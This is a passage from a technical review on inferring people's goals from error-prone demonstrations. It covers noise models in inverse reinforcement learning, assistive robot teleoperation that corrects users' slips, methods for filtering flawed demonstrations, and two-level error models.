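| Soundly | 98.1%, 8.7% | 73.9%, 90.7% | 86.9%, 91.4% |
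| Naive about temptation | 96.1%, 47.7% | 74.4%, 77.3% | 91.1%, 98.5% |
| Sophisticated about temptation | 96.7%, 48.0% | 77.1%, 74.5% | 91.8%, 98.8% |
| Short-sighted | 87.5%, 83.4% | 77.0%, 90.8% | 81.0%, 95.6% |
| Overconfident | 97.5%, 8.7% | 70.7%, 84.1% | 82.1%, 79.2% |
| Underconfident | 98.9%, 92.1% | 74.7%, 91.3% | 86.7%, 91.2% |

Learning the error earned 89.5% on average, against 79.7% for assuming Boltzmann noise. But the network that learned the error was also 13 points ahead with the demonstrator who planned soundly and made no random errors. Part of the gain therefore came from leaving out an incorrect assumption of noise, rather than from modeling mistakes.

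The noisy demonstrators give a fairer comparison because the Boltzmann assumption correctly describes their noise. Learning the error gained 21 and 24 points for the two demonstrators with time-inconsistent preferences and about 5 points for the short-sighted one. It did not reliably help with the overconfident and underconfident demonstrators, whose errors came from false beliefs about probabilities.

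The exact planner's results give even less support for modelling mistakes. It ignored every planning error, yet it beat the network that had learned the error with all six noise-free demonstrators, though it failed badly with most of the noisy ones. In these mazes, getting the noise wrong did far more harm than ignoring planning errors. Shah and colleagues conclude that learning the error helped less than planning with an approximate neural network hurt.

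The mazes may have made mistakes look less harmful than they are. Shah and colleagues suggest that a learner can do well just by finding the best square and staying there, which is easy if the demonstrator eventually reaches it. A task in which the best option sometimes disappears would also test whether the learner had ranked the remaining options correctly.

They also trained a version with no known rewards. It did nearly as well, averaging 86.4%, if the network started out as a good planner. Without that starting point, it earned only 2.6%, but it predicted the sound, noise-free demonstrator's actions in new mazes better than the version that had it (72% against 64%). A learner can therefore get better at predicting what someone will do while learning almost nothing about what she wants.

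The learners in this study received each demonstrator's complete policy, with the probability of every action in every square, so they never had to determine whether a single wrong step was a slip. An observer of real people would not have this information.

### Consistent errors without a named cause

Laidlaw and Dragan's Boltzmann policy distribution predicts that people will keep making the same errors but doesn't explain why. One setting controls how random each policy is, and they set it low so that each modeled person mostly does the same thing in the same situation.

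In reward inference, such a model should avoid counting one persistent error as many separate ones. But it ranks policies by how much reward they earn, not by how people come to adopt them. If two detours waste the same amount of time but an out-of-date map shows only one, the model assigns both the same probability, although far more people will take the one on the map. It therefore lacks the kind of information that moved the café's probability past even odds in the earlier example.

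Laidlaw and Dragan argue that their model should improve reward inference because it predicts people's actions better, but Shah and colleagues' results show that better predictions don't guarantee more accurate reward inference.

They did test whether the model helps a machine cooperate with a person, using a simulated partner trained on human games of Overcooked. Machines trained with their model scored consistently better than those trained with the ordinary Boltzmann model, but machines that could remember the partner's earlier actions did no better than those that couldn't. The gain seems to have come from training with a wide range of consistent partners, not from learning one partner's habits during the game. The machines already knew the reward, so this experiment didn't test goal inference either.

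### When errors are informative

*Human irrationality* shows in simulations that errors can make a person's goals easier to infer. The simulations used small artificial worlds with ten situations and 64 possible reward functions, and demonstrators with eight kinds of error, including short-sightedness, optimism and Boltzmann noise. Given 30 steps of behaviour, a learner that knew the exact kind and degree of error inferred the reward better from seven of the eight kinds, at their most informative settings, than from a perfect planner. Optimism was the most informative, followed by an error in judging how much control one has over random events, and then by Boltzmann noise.

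Boltzmann errors help with reward inference because their frequency shows how strongly a person prefers one option to another. Someone who prefers tea to coffee and always chooses perfectly would drink tea every time, however slight her preference, so her choices wouldn't show how strong it is.

Systematic errors can reveal goals in a similar way. In a driving simulation, a driver who planned far ahead merged between two cars however much she cared about speed. A driver who planned only a short way ahead went off the road to overtake if she cared a lot about speed, and merged if she cared less. A learner trying to infer which of four possible rewards a driver had could gain at most 1.386 nats of information. It gained 0.004 nats from the driver with the longest planning horizon and 0.696 from the one with the shortest, about as much as ruling out two of the four rewards.

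This benefit depends on having the right error model. When the learner wrongly assumed Boltzmann noise, it often did worse than if it had ignored the demonstrations. For example, a short-sighted person who can see only a small nearby reward will head for it. A Boltzmann learner assumes she has also considered the larger reward further away, so it concludes that she doesn't much want it.

The error model didn't have to be exact, though. Knowing the type of error but not its strength was often enough to beat the Boltzmann assumption. Even confusing two forms of short-sightedness did less harm than ignoring short-sightedness altogether.

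The comparison exaggerates the case against uniform noise because it fixed the Boltzmann learner's $\beta$ at 10, which kept its inferences confident however badly its assumption fitted. A learner that could adjust $\beta$ would have lowered it, since the behaviour fitted poorly under every reward, and so given the behaviour less weight. It might not have found the right answer, but it would have been less likely to do worse than its starting point.

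### Noise levels that vary

There are good reasons to adjust the noise level instead of modelling specific mistakes. Nobody has a complete list of human mistakes, and a learner that assumes the wrong one can infer the wrong goal. The exact planner in the maze study did very well without any model of mistakes, as long as it assumed the correct noise level. A learner can also estimate a noise level from the demonstrations, whereas it has to get the probabilities of mistaken plans from somewhere else.

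Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, infer $\beta$ and the person's goal together so that a robot can detect when someone cares about something that isn't on its list of possible goals. In their example, a person pushes a robot arm down to keep a cup close to the table, but none of the robot's candidate goals involves distance from the table. The push is improbable under all of them, so the estimate of $\beta$ falls and the robot treats the push as weak evidence about the person's goal.

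With a fixed slip rate of 5%, the learner put the odds that the commuter walked for the view at about $10^{23}$ to 1. If the learner instead fits the noise level to each goal, the best fit for someone who wants speed is $\beta = 0$, which makes the two routes equally likely each morning. The odds then fall to about 20,000 to 1. The learner is much better calibrated but still almost certain of the wrong goal, because no $\beta \geq 0$ makes someone who wants speed more likely to take the slower route than the faster one.

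If speed were the only goal on the list, a low $\beta$ would be a useful sign that the learner's model didn't fit her behavior, but it wouldn't show why. She might be careless, have a false belief or want something else. Bobu and colleagues also acknowledge the opposite danger, that a robot can attribute behavior driven by an unlisted goal to slight noise and miss the problem.

The noise level can also vary between situations. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) replaces $\beta$ with a function $\beta(s)$, so that a person can be skilled in one part of a task and clumsy in another. The probability of a path then depends on the product of $\beta(s)$ and the cost of each situation. With only one demonstrator, the learner can't tell whether $\beta(s)$ or the cost is small. A demonstrator who moves carelessly near a vase may be clumsy there or may not mind breaking it.

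Lerner's solution is to observe several people who share a goal but differ in skill. If some of them are careful near the vase, the learner has reason to think that they all want to avoid breaking it and that the others are clumsy. Lerner recovered the settings of simulated demonstrators in a small grid but didn't run the planned comparisons on human data, so the benefit for goal inference is untested.

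Researchers have also varied the noise level with the type of feedback, the expertise of the person giving it and the difficulty of the question. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) set a separate $\beta$ for each choice. They worked with preferences between pairs of answers, which developers use to train language models, rather than demonstrations.

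Their example of a biased choice is the "Linda problem". People read about a politically active woman and often judge it more probable that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller, which is impossible. This is a mistake in reasoning, and someone who makes it once will probably make it again on similar questions. Horter and colleagues have a language model estimate the probability $D$ that a bias influenced each choice, and then set

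$$\beta = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(\theta-D)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is a threshold and $k$ controls how sharply $\beta$ falls once $D$ passes it. When $\beta$ is near zero, the choice has almost no effect on the inferred reward.

They simulated the biased choices by labelling the wrong answer as preferred in three out of four cases. A language model trained with their method answered 67.6% of questions correctly on the larger of two test sets, up from 42.4% before training. Accuracy fell to about 1.8% with any of several fixed values of $\beta$.

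The collapse follows from the formula for comparisons. If people choose the wrong answer 75% of the time, a learner with a fixed $\beta$ infers that the wrong answer's reward is higher by $1.10/\beta$. Changing $\beta$ changes the size of this gap but not which answer has the higher reward. If each choice has its own $\beta$, the learner can infer a higher reward for the right answer even with three wrong choices for every right one, as long as the right choice's $\beta$ is more than three times that of each wrong one.

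A variable noise level can correct even repeated mistakes, but only if the learner has information about which choices are unreliable. Random values of $\beta$ failed just as fixed ones did. Where the judging model recognised a bias more than 85% of the time, accuracy rose by more than 80 points over the fixed-$\beta$ baseline, but where its accuracy was below 55%, the gain was at most one point. The researchers also chose $k$ and $\theta$ using questions with known answers and corrected the judge with 20 labelled examples of each bias. The baselines had no comparable information about which choices were wrong.

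This method also discards evidence that a model of the mistake could use. If a judge flagged filling a broken kettle as an error, the learner would ignore a clear sign that the person wanted hot water. Reducing the weight of mistaken actions makes more sense when there are plenty of sound actions to learn from, because little evidence may remain if most demonstrations contain the same mistake.

### Separating slips and mistakes in a real kitchen

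Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues (2021), in *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors*, separated the two kinds of error in real people's behaviour. Participants had two minutes to memorise three recipes, then prepared 25 dishes in a mock kitchen, looking briefly at the menu after every five. The researchers made the salt and sugar look the same, so someone who reached for salt and took sugar was usually acting on a false belief about what was in the container. Other errors came from poor memory or carelessness.

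About 24% of the recorded actions were errors, with mix-ups of salt and sugar accounting for 7 percentage points and all other errors for 17. The learner inferred a rate of random error and each person's "blind spots", the features of the kitchen that person couldn't perceive. It identified the exact pair of confusing locations about 30% of the time, compared with about 0.2% for random guessing.

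Estimating the two kinds of error together mattered. When the researchers fixed the random error rate at 1%, the learner attributed ordinary forgetfulness to blind spots that did not exist. A fixed rate of 20%, close to the true rate, worked about as well as estimating it. These results support separating slips from mistakes, but they also show that a model of mistakes can do badly if it allows for too few slips.

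The learner in the study was told the recipe, the right actions and which of the participants' actions were errors, and it only had to explain the errors. The study therefore doesn't test whether the learner can infer a goal, such as which dish someone was trying to make.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies varies the amounts of slipping and mistaken planning independently and measures how well a learner infers people's goals. Shah and colleagues come closest, but they used programs as demonstrators, either included noise or left it out, and tested each planning error at only one strength. They also didn't test a learner with separate, explicit models of the two kinds of error.

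A suitable experiment could use a simple computer game in which each participant drives a cart through a warehouse to collect one of four items. The researchers would assign the item without telling the learner. To vary slips, the software would replace 0%, 5% or 20% of the participants' inputs with random ones. To vary mistakes, the researchers would give none, a quarter or half of the participants an old map that shows one item in its former place. Combining each slip rate with each proportion of old maps would give nine conditions.

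The researchers would know exactly when each replaced input happened, but these inputs would not be true slips because the participants wouldn't have made them. A second version could produce real slips by adding time pressure or a distracting task, although this might also make people plan less carefully. The researchers could check for this by asking participants to draw their intended route before they set off.

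The comparison would need at least four learners. The first would use Boltzmann noise with a fitted $\beta$, and the second would let $\beta$ vary by person and place. The third would use a two-level error model, with the probabilities of slips and mistaken routes taken from a separate group of participants. The fourth would use the same two-level model but with the wrong old map, to measure the harm from assuming a mistake that people don't make. All four should use the same planner, and it should be exact, because approximate planning hid the differences in the maze study.

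The researchers should score the probability that each learner assigns to the true item, halfway through the route and at the end. If separating the errors helps, the two-level model's lead over fitted Boltzmann noise should grow as more people use the old map, and change little as random inputs become more common. If a $\beta$ that varies by place does equally well, that simpler fix is enough for this kind of task. Results from the learner with the wrong map would show how accurate a model of mistakes must be to be worth using.

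## Robot trials that correct, filter or model demonstrator errors

Robot trials usually measure whether the robot does its job better, not whether it has correctly inferred the person's goal. Some systems correct a person's errors while she steers the robot, and others drop flawed recordings before training or try to model the errors in them. Their designers seldom try to separate slips from mistaken plans. The difference still affects how well the systems work, because a method that handles scattered errors can fail when a person or a whole group makes the same error every time.

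### Correcting sips and puffs

Some people with severe motor impairments can steer a wheelchair or robot arm only by sipping or puffing on a straw. The device registers hard and soft sips and hard and soft puffs. These four inputs are too few to control every direction of movement at once, so the user moves the robot in one direction at a time and uses the same straw to switch between directions, or modes. If she puffs too hard, the robot may switch modes when she wanted it to move.

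Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi and Argall (2021), in *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots*, model such slips explicitly. They distinguish what the user wants the robot to do (the task action $a$), what she means to do with the straw (the intended input $u$) and what the device registers (the measured input $m$). The system sees only $m$ and infers $a$:

$$P(a \mid m) \propto P(a) \sum_{u} P(m \mid u)\,P(u \mid a)$$

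$P(a)$ is the probability that she wants each action at this point in the task. $P(u \mid a)$ describes how well she understands the controls, and $P(m \mid u)$ describes how reliably she produces the input she intends. $P(m \mid u)$ covers slips, such as puffing harder than she meant to. $P(u \mid a)$ covers mistakes, such as wrongly believing that a hard puff moves the robot forward, as well as lapses in which she briefly forgets the right input. The formula is a two-level error model in which the "plan" is a single sip or puff.

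Suppose a soft puff moves the robot forward, a hard puff switches modes, and the user knows this. The device registers 15% of her soft puffs and 90% of her hard puffs as hard. Halfway down a corridor, there is a 95% chance she wants to go forward and a 5% chance she wants to switch modes. If the device registers a hard puff there, the odds are about 3 to 1 that she wanted to go forward. If it registers a hard puff at a corner where both actions are equally likely, the odds are 6 to 1 that she wanted to switch modes.

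Gopinath and colleagues measured the two error distributions separately for each user. For $P(u \mid a)$, they taught the user the controls, showed her a picture of a robot action and asked her to select the matching input. For $P(m \mid u)$, they displayed the name of an input, such as "Soft Puff", and recorded what the device registered when she tried to produce it. She had five seconds for each prompt. In both tests, unlike in an ordinary demonstration, the researchers knew what the user was trying to do.

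During the task, the system stepped in only when the input it inferred differed from the measured one and its confidence in the inference was fairly high. One version replaced the measured input with the inferred one, while the other blocked the measured input without replacing it.

Ten people tried input correction, input blocking and no assistance in 360 runs. In each run, they had 50 seconds to steer a simulated robot along a predefined path, turn it at a corner and reach the target. Correcting the inputs made the runs significantly faster than no assistance, raised the success rate and reduced reported workload. Blocking the inputs made the runs slower than no assistance.

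Gopinath and colleagues suggest a likely reason. The robot had three modes arranged in a circle, so two switches in the wrong direction had the same effect as one in the right direction. Without assistance, someone who kept switching the wrong way still reached the mode she wanted, but the blocking system rejected each attempt and left her in the same mode. Even so, participants rated blocking as easier to use than no assistance.

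Someone who repeats the same wrong command has probably misunderstood the controls. When the command is blocked, she learns that it is wrong but not which one is right. Gopinath and colleagues propose using blocking for training, where a user can learn from the rejections. A correction is more useful to someone who understands the controls but can't always produce the right puff, because she has less to learn.

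The trial's main weakness is that the route was predefined, which gave the system the best action at every moment. A much simpler system that replaced every wrong input with the best one, without modelling slips, might have done as well, but the trial didn't include one. In successful runs, people made the minimum of five mode switches with either form of assistance and up to three times as many without it. But a system that is given the route and rejects most departures from it would be very unlikely to produce a different result.

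Gopinath and colleagues also simulated users with four levels of noise in their understanding of the controls and four in their execution. Correcting did better than blocking, which did better than no assistance, but the advantages shrank as users' understanding got worse. The simulation varied the two sources of error independently, as the proposed warehouse experiment would, but it measured the number of steps instead of accuracy in inferring a goal. It also drew each misunderstanding afresh at random, whereas a person with a false belief about the controls would give the same wrong input every time. The simulated misunderstandings therefore behaved more like slips than like real mistakes.

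An earlier pilot by the same researchers suggests that the control scheme causes many of the errors. They compared the straw with a joystick and switches around the head. When they restricted the joystick and head switches to the straw's control scheme, people performed worse with them, and the differences between the devices largely disappeared. An error model may therefore transfer better between devices that share a control scheme than between different schemes on the same device.

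### A real arm without a known route

*Interface-Aware Assistance for 7-DoF Robot Arm Teleoperation* (Nejati Javaremi, Loke and Argall) removed the need for a predefined route. Two people with spinal cord injuries used the straw to steer a seven-joint arm to take a cup from a shelf and put it down in a confined space. The system predicted where each command would move the arm, and treated the command as unintended if the arm would hit something. It then estimated the intended command from the user's two personal error distributions, the previous command and the time since that command. If it was confident enough in the estimate, it corrected the input. Otherwise, it blocked the input.

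Each person did two runs with assistance and two without.

| | First user, unassisted | First user, assisted | Second user, unassisted | Second user, assisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Collisions | 0, 2 | 0, 0 | 5, 6 | 0, 0 |
| Mode switches | 34, 49 | 33, 61 | 135, 126 | 171, 206 |
| Time in seconds | 119, 167 | 124, 149 | 455, 528 | 350, 351 |

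The assistance eliminated collisions and cut the second user's average time by nearly 30%. The lack of collisions doesn't show that the system inferred her intentions correctly, because a system that blocks every command leading to a collision will prevent collisions whatever the user meant. The number of mode switches rose, and the researchers list wrong guesses by the system as one possible cause. Both participants sometimes found the robot obstructive.

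Treating every dangerous command as unintended makes sense for slips but not for mistakes. A user who misjudges the distance to a shelf intends the command that would cause the collision. If the system replaces her command with movement in another direction, it treats her mistake as a slip. A warning that the shelf is closer than it looks would serve her better.

The researchers also had trouble measuring the personal distributions. To test how well people understood the controls, they had them match inputs to actions. This task is quite unlike steering an arm, and it confused the first user. Her answers produced a noisy model of her, even though she completed every run.

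*Task-agnostic and interface-aware handling of unintended interface operation for robot arm teleoperation* (*International Journal of Robotics Research*, 2025) later presented the same kind of assistance for a seven-joint arm, again through case studies of people with spinal cord injuries. In *Interface-level Intent Inference for Environment-agnostic Robot Teleoperation Assistance*, Loke and Argall (2025) trained a neural network to infer the intended sips and puffs from patterns over time, without information about the task, the surroundings or the robot. In their trial with users who had spinal cord injuries, the network reduced collisions, and participants found the robot easier and more intuitive to operate.

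### Filtering flawed demonstrations

A system that learns from recordings can't correct the person's inputs as she makes them, but it can ignore the parts that look wrong. *Behavioral cloning from noisy demonstrations*, by Sasaki and Yamashina, describes a method that favours actions that occur often, so occasional errors count for less. In *Good in Bad (GiB)*, Sojib, Ghattas and colleagues (2026) note that the method needs no labels but generalises poorly in complex tasks and has trouble learning from camera images.

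Behavior Cloning for Error Discovery (BED), the algorithm that Sojib and Begum tested on Layman V1.0, judges whole demonstrations. It gives each demonstration $i$ a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 while it trains a policy to imitate them. Leaving out some constants, it minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\big(c A_i + h G_i + q Z_i\big) + k\Big(mN - \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\Big)^2$$

$A_i$ measures how badly the policy predicts the demonstration's actions, $G_i$ measures how far its final state is from the average final state, and $Z_i$ measures how far its path is from the average path. The constants $c$, $h$, $q$ and $k$ set the importance of each term. $N$ is the number of demonstrations, and $m$ is the share that someone expects to be good. A demonstration unlike the others adds a lot to the total, so the algorithm pushes its weight towards 0. Without the last term, the algorithm could minimise the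 total by discarding every demonstration.

BED discards a whole demonstration because of one bad step, which is wasteful when each demonstration takes a person minutes to record. Good in Bad tries to keep the rest. It divides every demonstration into subtasks, such as picking up a coffee pod and putting it in the machine. It uses the demonstrations that BED rates as good to work out the usual range of situations in each subtask. It then scores each attempt at a subtask by its average distance from that range, giving more weight to departures in directions where good demonstrations vary little. It discards the attempts with the highest scores, and the researchers choose how many.

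Sojib and colleagues collected demonstrations of four simulated tasks from one expert and five novices aged 31 to 61 with no technical or gaming background. For each task, they combined 30 or 40 expert demonstrations with 20 or 30 from the novices. They also trained a real robot arm to pick up a piece of broccoli, put it in a drawer and close the drawer. The table compares the policies they trained on different selections of the data.

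| Training data | Mean success on four simulated tasks | Success on the full real task |
|---|---|---|
| All demonstrations | 65% | 15% |
| Good demonstrations only, using known labels | 71% | 15% |
| Demonstrations kept by BED | 71% | 45% |
| Subtasks kept by Good in Bad | 73% | 70% |

In simulation, Good in Bad outperformed training on unfiltered data by eight percentage points but BED by only two. Results varied by several points between training runs, so the two-point difference could easily be chance. Most of the benefit seems to have come from removing flawed demonstrations, and little from keeping their good parts.

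Performance rose much more on the real robot, from 15% to 70%, but the flawed demonstrations were staged. Sojib and colleagues thought it unsafe to let novices make errors with a real arm, so two of the authors recorded 40 good demonstrations and 20 that imitated common errors. The result therefore shows how well the method handles the errors researchers expect novices to make, which may be cleaner and easier to spot than novices' actual errors.

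In the real trials, removing all 20 flawed demonstrations raised the success rate on each of the three subtasks (from 20% to 45% for picking up the broccoli, for example) but left the full task at 15%. If errors in the data were the robot's main problem, the 40 good demonstrations alone should have produced a higher success rate on the full task than all 60 did. Good in Bad may have gained from the extra data in the usable parts of the flawed recordings. That can't fully explain why BED, which doesn't split recordings, reached 45%, unless BED kept some of the flawed demonstrations and benefited from them. Each 15% figure also represents only three successes in 20 test runs.

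How much data is discarded also matters. The simulated robot did best at putting a nut on a peg after the researchers removed 40 subtask attempts. Removing fewer left errors in the data, and removing more left too little to learn from. Someone using the method at home would need to know roughly how many errors they had made, or do enough test runs to find out.

### When most demonstrators share a mistake

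Good in Bad assumes that good demonstrations outnumber flawed ones. Sojib and colleagues warn that the method will probably learn bad behaviour if flawed demonstrations dominate. Scattered slips seldom violate this assumption, even when they are frequent, because different slips don't form a consistent competing pattern.

Suppose demonstrators putting away a mug choose the right drawer 80% of the time and slip to each of four wrong drawers 5% of the time. A simple filter that weights each action by how common it is raises the right drawer's share from 80% to 98%. Now suppose there are no slips, but 60% of the demonstrators wrongly believe that mugs belong in the top drawer. The same filter raises the wrong drawer's share from 60% to 69%, and a second pass raises it to 84%. A stricter filter that keeps only the most common pattern raises it to 100%, discarding every correct demonstration as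 an error.

In the second case, filtering is worse than imitating the demonstrations in their observed proportions, which would use the right drawer 40% of the time. BED's comparison of final states doesn't help either, because most demonstrations end with the mug in the wrong drawer, which shifts the average final state towards that drawer.

Whether the filter removes an error depends on how many demonstrations share it, not on whether it is a slip or a mistake. If only one demonstrator in twenty has the wrong drawer in mind, the filter will probably remove her mistake along with everyone's slips. But a badly designed control panel could make most people slip in the same way. Slips are usually in the minority, but mistakes often aren't, particularly when a robot learns from one person at home. If that person always uses the wrong drawer, the filter has no correct demonstrations to compare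 with hers.

Filters can also remove sound but unusual methods. Sojib and colleagues tested this with 60 demonstrations of moving a pot. In 20 the robot took the left handle, in 20 the right, and 20 contained errors. BED found all the flawed demonstrations and kept both ways of holding the pot. This is encouraging, but each way had 20 examples, so the test doesn't show whether BED would keep a method that only one person used, such as the expert surgeon's harmless transition between gestures.

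### Learning from demonstrators of mixed skill

Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, showed that a learner can sometimes do without a good majority if it knows who gave each demonstration. They assume that everyone mixes the same good and poor behaviour in different proportions:

$$\rho_i(s,a) = \alpha_i\,\rho_{\text{good}}(s,a) + (1-\alpha_i)\,\rho_{\text{poor}}(s,a)$$

Here $\rho_i(s,a)$ is how often demonstrator $i$'s data contain action $a$ in situation $s$, and $\alpha_i$ is the share of her data that is good. The learner does not receive these shares as input. It trains a classifier to predict who performed each action, and alternates between sorting actions into two groups with that classifier and re-estimating each person's skill.

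Suppose Ann puts the mug in the right drawer 30% of the time and Bob does so 10% of the time. Both usually get it wrong, so a majority filter would learn the wrong drawer. But if they give the same number of demonstrations, 75% of the mugs in the right drawer are Ann's, compared with 44% of those in the wrong drawer. This difference lets the learner separate the two kinds of action.

The data alone don't show which kind is good, because "Ann is more skilled" and "Bob is more skilled" fit them equally well. This is much like Armstrong and Mindermann's pair in which both the planner and the reward are reversed. Pan and colleagues resolve this by asking an expert to check a few of the learner's labels. They used five checks in the main experiments, but one worked about as well.

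Pan and colleagues used six simulated agents as demonstrators in each of four movement tasks. Good actions came from a fully trained controller and poor ones from an early version of the same controller, so the poor actions were systematic rather than random. In the hardest test, only 5% to 15% of each agent's data was good. The table compares the learner's reward in that test with the best result from the other methods they tried on the same mixed data, and with the reward of a learner given only the good data.

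| Simulated body | Best other method | Pan and colleagues | Good data only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (four legs) | 1,473 | 5,932 | 5,542 |
| HalfCheetah (two legs) | 3,976 | 7,335 | 9,194 |
| Swimmer | 49 | 195 | 244 |
| Walker (two legs) | 1,140 | 2,962 | 3,533 |

A learner can therefore succeed even when about 90% of its data shows the same pattern of poor behaviour. But after sorting the recordings, this learner also practised in the simulated environment and used its own attempts to refine its labels. In the hardest test, between 21% and 57% of the actions it first labelled as good were poor, and practice reduced this to 12% or less. A home robot handling crockery couldn't practise as freely, because its mistakes could break things.

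Pan and colleagues also set the share of data the learner should treat as good to the true average. When they raised that share from 10% to 20% in the Ant task, the reward fell from 5,932 to 1,757. Like Good in Bad, their method requires knowing roughly how much of the data is flawed.

The method also needs demonstrators who differ. If Ann and Bob both used the wrong drawer 70% of the time, the classifier would find no difference between them. Comparing demonstrators also can't reveal the right drawer if none of them knows it. The differences might be larger among people who actually hold false beliefs than in the simulations, because each person would nearly always use the drawer they believed was right.

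### Separate temperatures for strategy and movement

*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) infers a task from one to three demonstrations and lets the robot plan its own way to do it, whereas filters select which actions to copy without inferring the demonstrator's goal. A vision-language model, which processes images and text, proposes short computer programs that describe the task, such as putting fruit in a bowl and then standing the utensils in a cup. A planner scores each program by how sensible the demonstration would have been if that were the task. The vision-language model then uses the scores to revise its proposals.

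The score comes from a two-level error model. Here $g$ is the task in the scene at hand, $\tau$ is the recorded movement, and $p$ is a strategy, such as picking up a mug and putting it on a coaster. Zandonati and colleagues use a Boltzmann model at each level:

$$P(\tau \mid p, g) \propto q(\tau \mid p, g)\,e^{-\beta_{\text{move}}\,C(\tau)}, \qquad P(p \mid g) \propto e^{-\beta_{\text{plan}}\,F(p)}$$

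$C(\tau)$ is the cost of the movement, such as its length, and $q$ is the probability that the planner would propose it. The parameters $\beta_{\text{move}}$ and $\beta_{\text{plan}}$ are inverse temperatures, so a higher value means less randomness. Having separate parameters lets the learner assume that someone chooses sensible strategies but carries them out clumsily, or the reverse. If both levels shared one parameter, a learner that allowed for shaky hands would also have to allow for poor strategies.

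$F(p)$ measures the cost of a strategy when the person can't count on finding the best possible movement:

$$F(p) = -\frac{1}{\beta_{\text{move}}} \log \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim q}\big[e^{-\beta_{\text{move}}\,C(\tau)}\big]$$

Movements that fail contribute zero to the average. Suppose that $\beta_{\text{move}}$ is 1 and every movement under one strategy succeeds at a cost of 2, which makes that strategy's $F$ also 2. Under another strategy, one movement in a hundred succeeds at a cost of 0.5 and the rest fail, so its $F$ is about 5.1. The model therefore predicts that people will prefer the reliable strategy, even though the other one has a lower cost when it succeeds.

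The planner can't consider every strategy and movement, so it checks which strategies fit the recording, generates some alternatives that the person could have used, and estimates each $F$ from a sample of movements. The alternatives matter because a detour suggests that the person wanted something along the way only if a more direct strategy was available. A task description also scores higher if it includes a condition that would rarely hold by accident. For example, if the person keeps a mug upright throughout, a description that includes "keep it upright" is a better explanation than "put it on the coaster" alone.

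This model allows for inefficient plans but not failed ones, because it gives a recording zero probability under any task that the recording doesn't complete. Zandonati and colleagues give the example of someone who holds a mug over a coaster but then puts it elsewhere. The system can't infer that she wanted it on the coaster. It would also rule out making tea as the goal of someone who failed because their kettle was broken. The paper cites Meltzoff's study of failed attempts as an example of how people learn, but its model would exclude the goals that the infants in that study seemed to infer.

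If the person first puts the mug in the wrong place and then moves it to the coaster, the intended task still has some probability, but how much depends on the settings. In the two-dimensional tests, $\beta_{\text{plan}}$ was 0.5 and each grasp added 80 to the cost. If the other costs are equal, these values make a strategy with one unnecessary grasp $e^{-40}$ times as likely as one without it, or about four in a billion billion. That would strongly favor a task in which the extra grasp was deliberate. A second temperature helps with strategic errors only if someone sets it and the costs to match how often people make those errors.

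### What the robot results test

Zandonati and colleagues first tested the system on 35 tasks of moving shapes around a flat surface, using demonstrations people gave by remote control. They compared it with the same vision-language model revising its own proposals without scores from the planner. The table shows how often the inferred program led to success in new layouts.

| Tasks | Demonstrations | With the planner's scores | Without them |
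|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 1 | 30% | 19% |
| Spatial | 3 | 59% | 22% |
| With conditions, counting or ordering | 3 | 24% | 14% |

They then used a real robot arm for four longer tasks, including sorting coloured blocks and tidying utensils. The system found the right program for three of the four tasks, with either one demonstration or three. In reconstructions of new scenes, its plans succeeded 42% of the time after one demonstration and 57% after three. On the physical arm, missed and dropped objects caused further failures.

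Removing the planner's scores reduced the 57% to 10%. A version that also withheld the reconstructed scene from the vision-language model did better than 10%, and Zandonati and colleagues report an overall lead of 28 percentage points over such baselines. Scoring the programs clearly helped, but the score combines several things: rejecting programs that the demonstration doesn't satisfy, comparing the person's strategy with alternatives, rewarding specific descriptions and allowing for two levels of error.

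No ablation (a test that removes one part of a system) isolates the effect of the two temperatures. The researchers varied the number of rounds of revision and removed the scores, the scene reconstruction and the strategies extracted from the recording. They didn't compare two temperatures with one, and they kept both fixed throughout the two-dimensional tests. Much of the gain could have come from rejecting impossible programs, which doesn't require a model of human error. In one published example, the vision-language model changed the order of two stages after the planner's feedback showed that the demonstrator had finished the supposed second stage before the first.

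Researchers could run a fairly simple direct test by keeping the proposals and all the checks, then comparing the current score with one that uses a single temperature and one that assumes perfect strategies. The demonstrations would need known errors, including unnecessary grasps and inefficient orders as well as clumsy movements. If the demonstrators in the existing tests mostly chose efficient strategies, the choice of $\beta_{\text{plan}}$ may have made little difference to the results.

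### Recovery and failure as training data

Removing an error from the training data often removes the recovery that followed it. A robot trained only on error-free demonstrations of making coffee has no example of how to recover if it knocks over the pod.

One of Sojib and colleagues' recordings contains such a recovery. While the simulated robot is picking up a coffee pod, the demonstrator makes it nudge the pod upright, a situation that is rare in the other recordings. The distance from normal behaviour jumps there, then falls over the next 200 steps as the demonstration returns to normal. Good in Bad scores a subtask by its average distance, so it could easily discard the recovery along with the error.

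Sojib and colleagues suggest using the fall in distance to find recoveries automatically, but leave this to future work. Their current method divides a demonstration into a fixed number of subtasks, which they acknowledge can fail when someone goes back and retries a step. Retrying is one of the most common ways to recover, so the method may badly divide the most informative recordings.

Ideally, the robot would learn the recovery without learning the action that made it necessary. This should be easier for slips that people correct at once, because the error and the recovery are close together. Someone with a mistaken plan may complete several subtasks before correcting it. Those steps all look orderly, so a filter that examines one subtask at a time may flag nothing until the person goes back.

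Robotics researchers studied demonstrations that failed outright long before these methods appeared. In *Donut as I do*, Grollman and Billard (2011) challenged the usual assumption that a demonstration is worth reproducing. They treated a failed attempt as an example of what not to do and examined two methods that make a robot avoid repeating the person's errors.

How much a robot's attempt should differ from a failed demonstration depends on why the demonstration failed. If someone throws a ball at a basket and it falls just short, a good throw is probably very similar to theirs. If they throw it perfectly into the wrong basket, small changes to the throw won't help, and the robot needs to aim at a different basket.

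## Tutoring software that separates slips from misconceptions

Designers of tutoring software set the exercises, so unlike the designers of most robots that learn from people, they know what the person is trying to do. They still have to decide whether a wrong answer came from a careless slip or from a misconception, which is a wrong rule that the pupil applies as intended. A slip needs no extra lesson, but a pupil with a wrong rule will probably keep making mistakes until someone corrects it.

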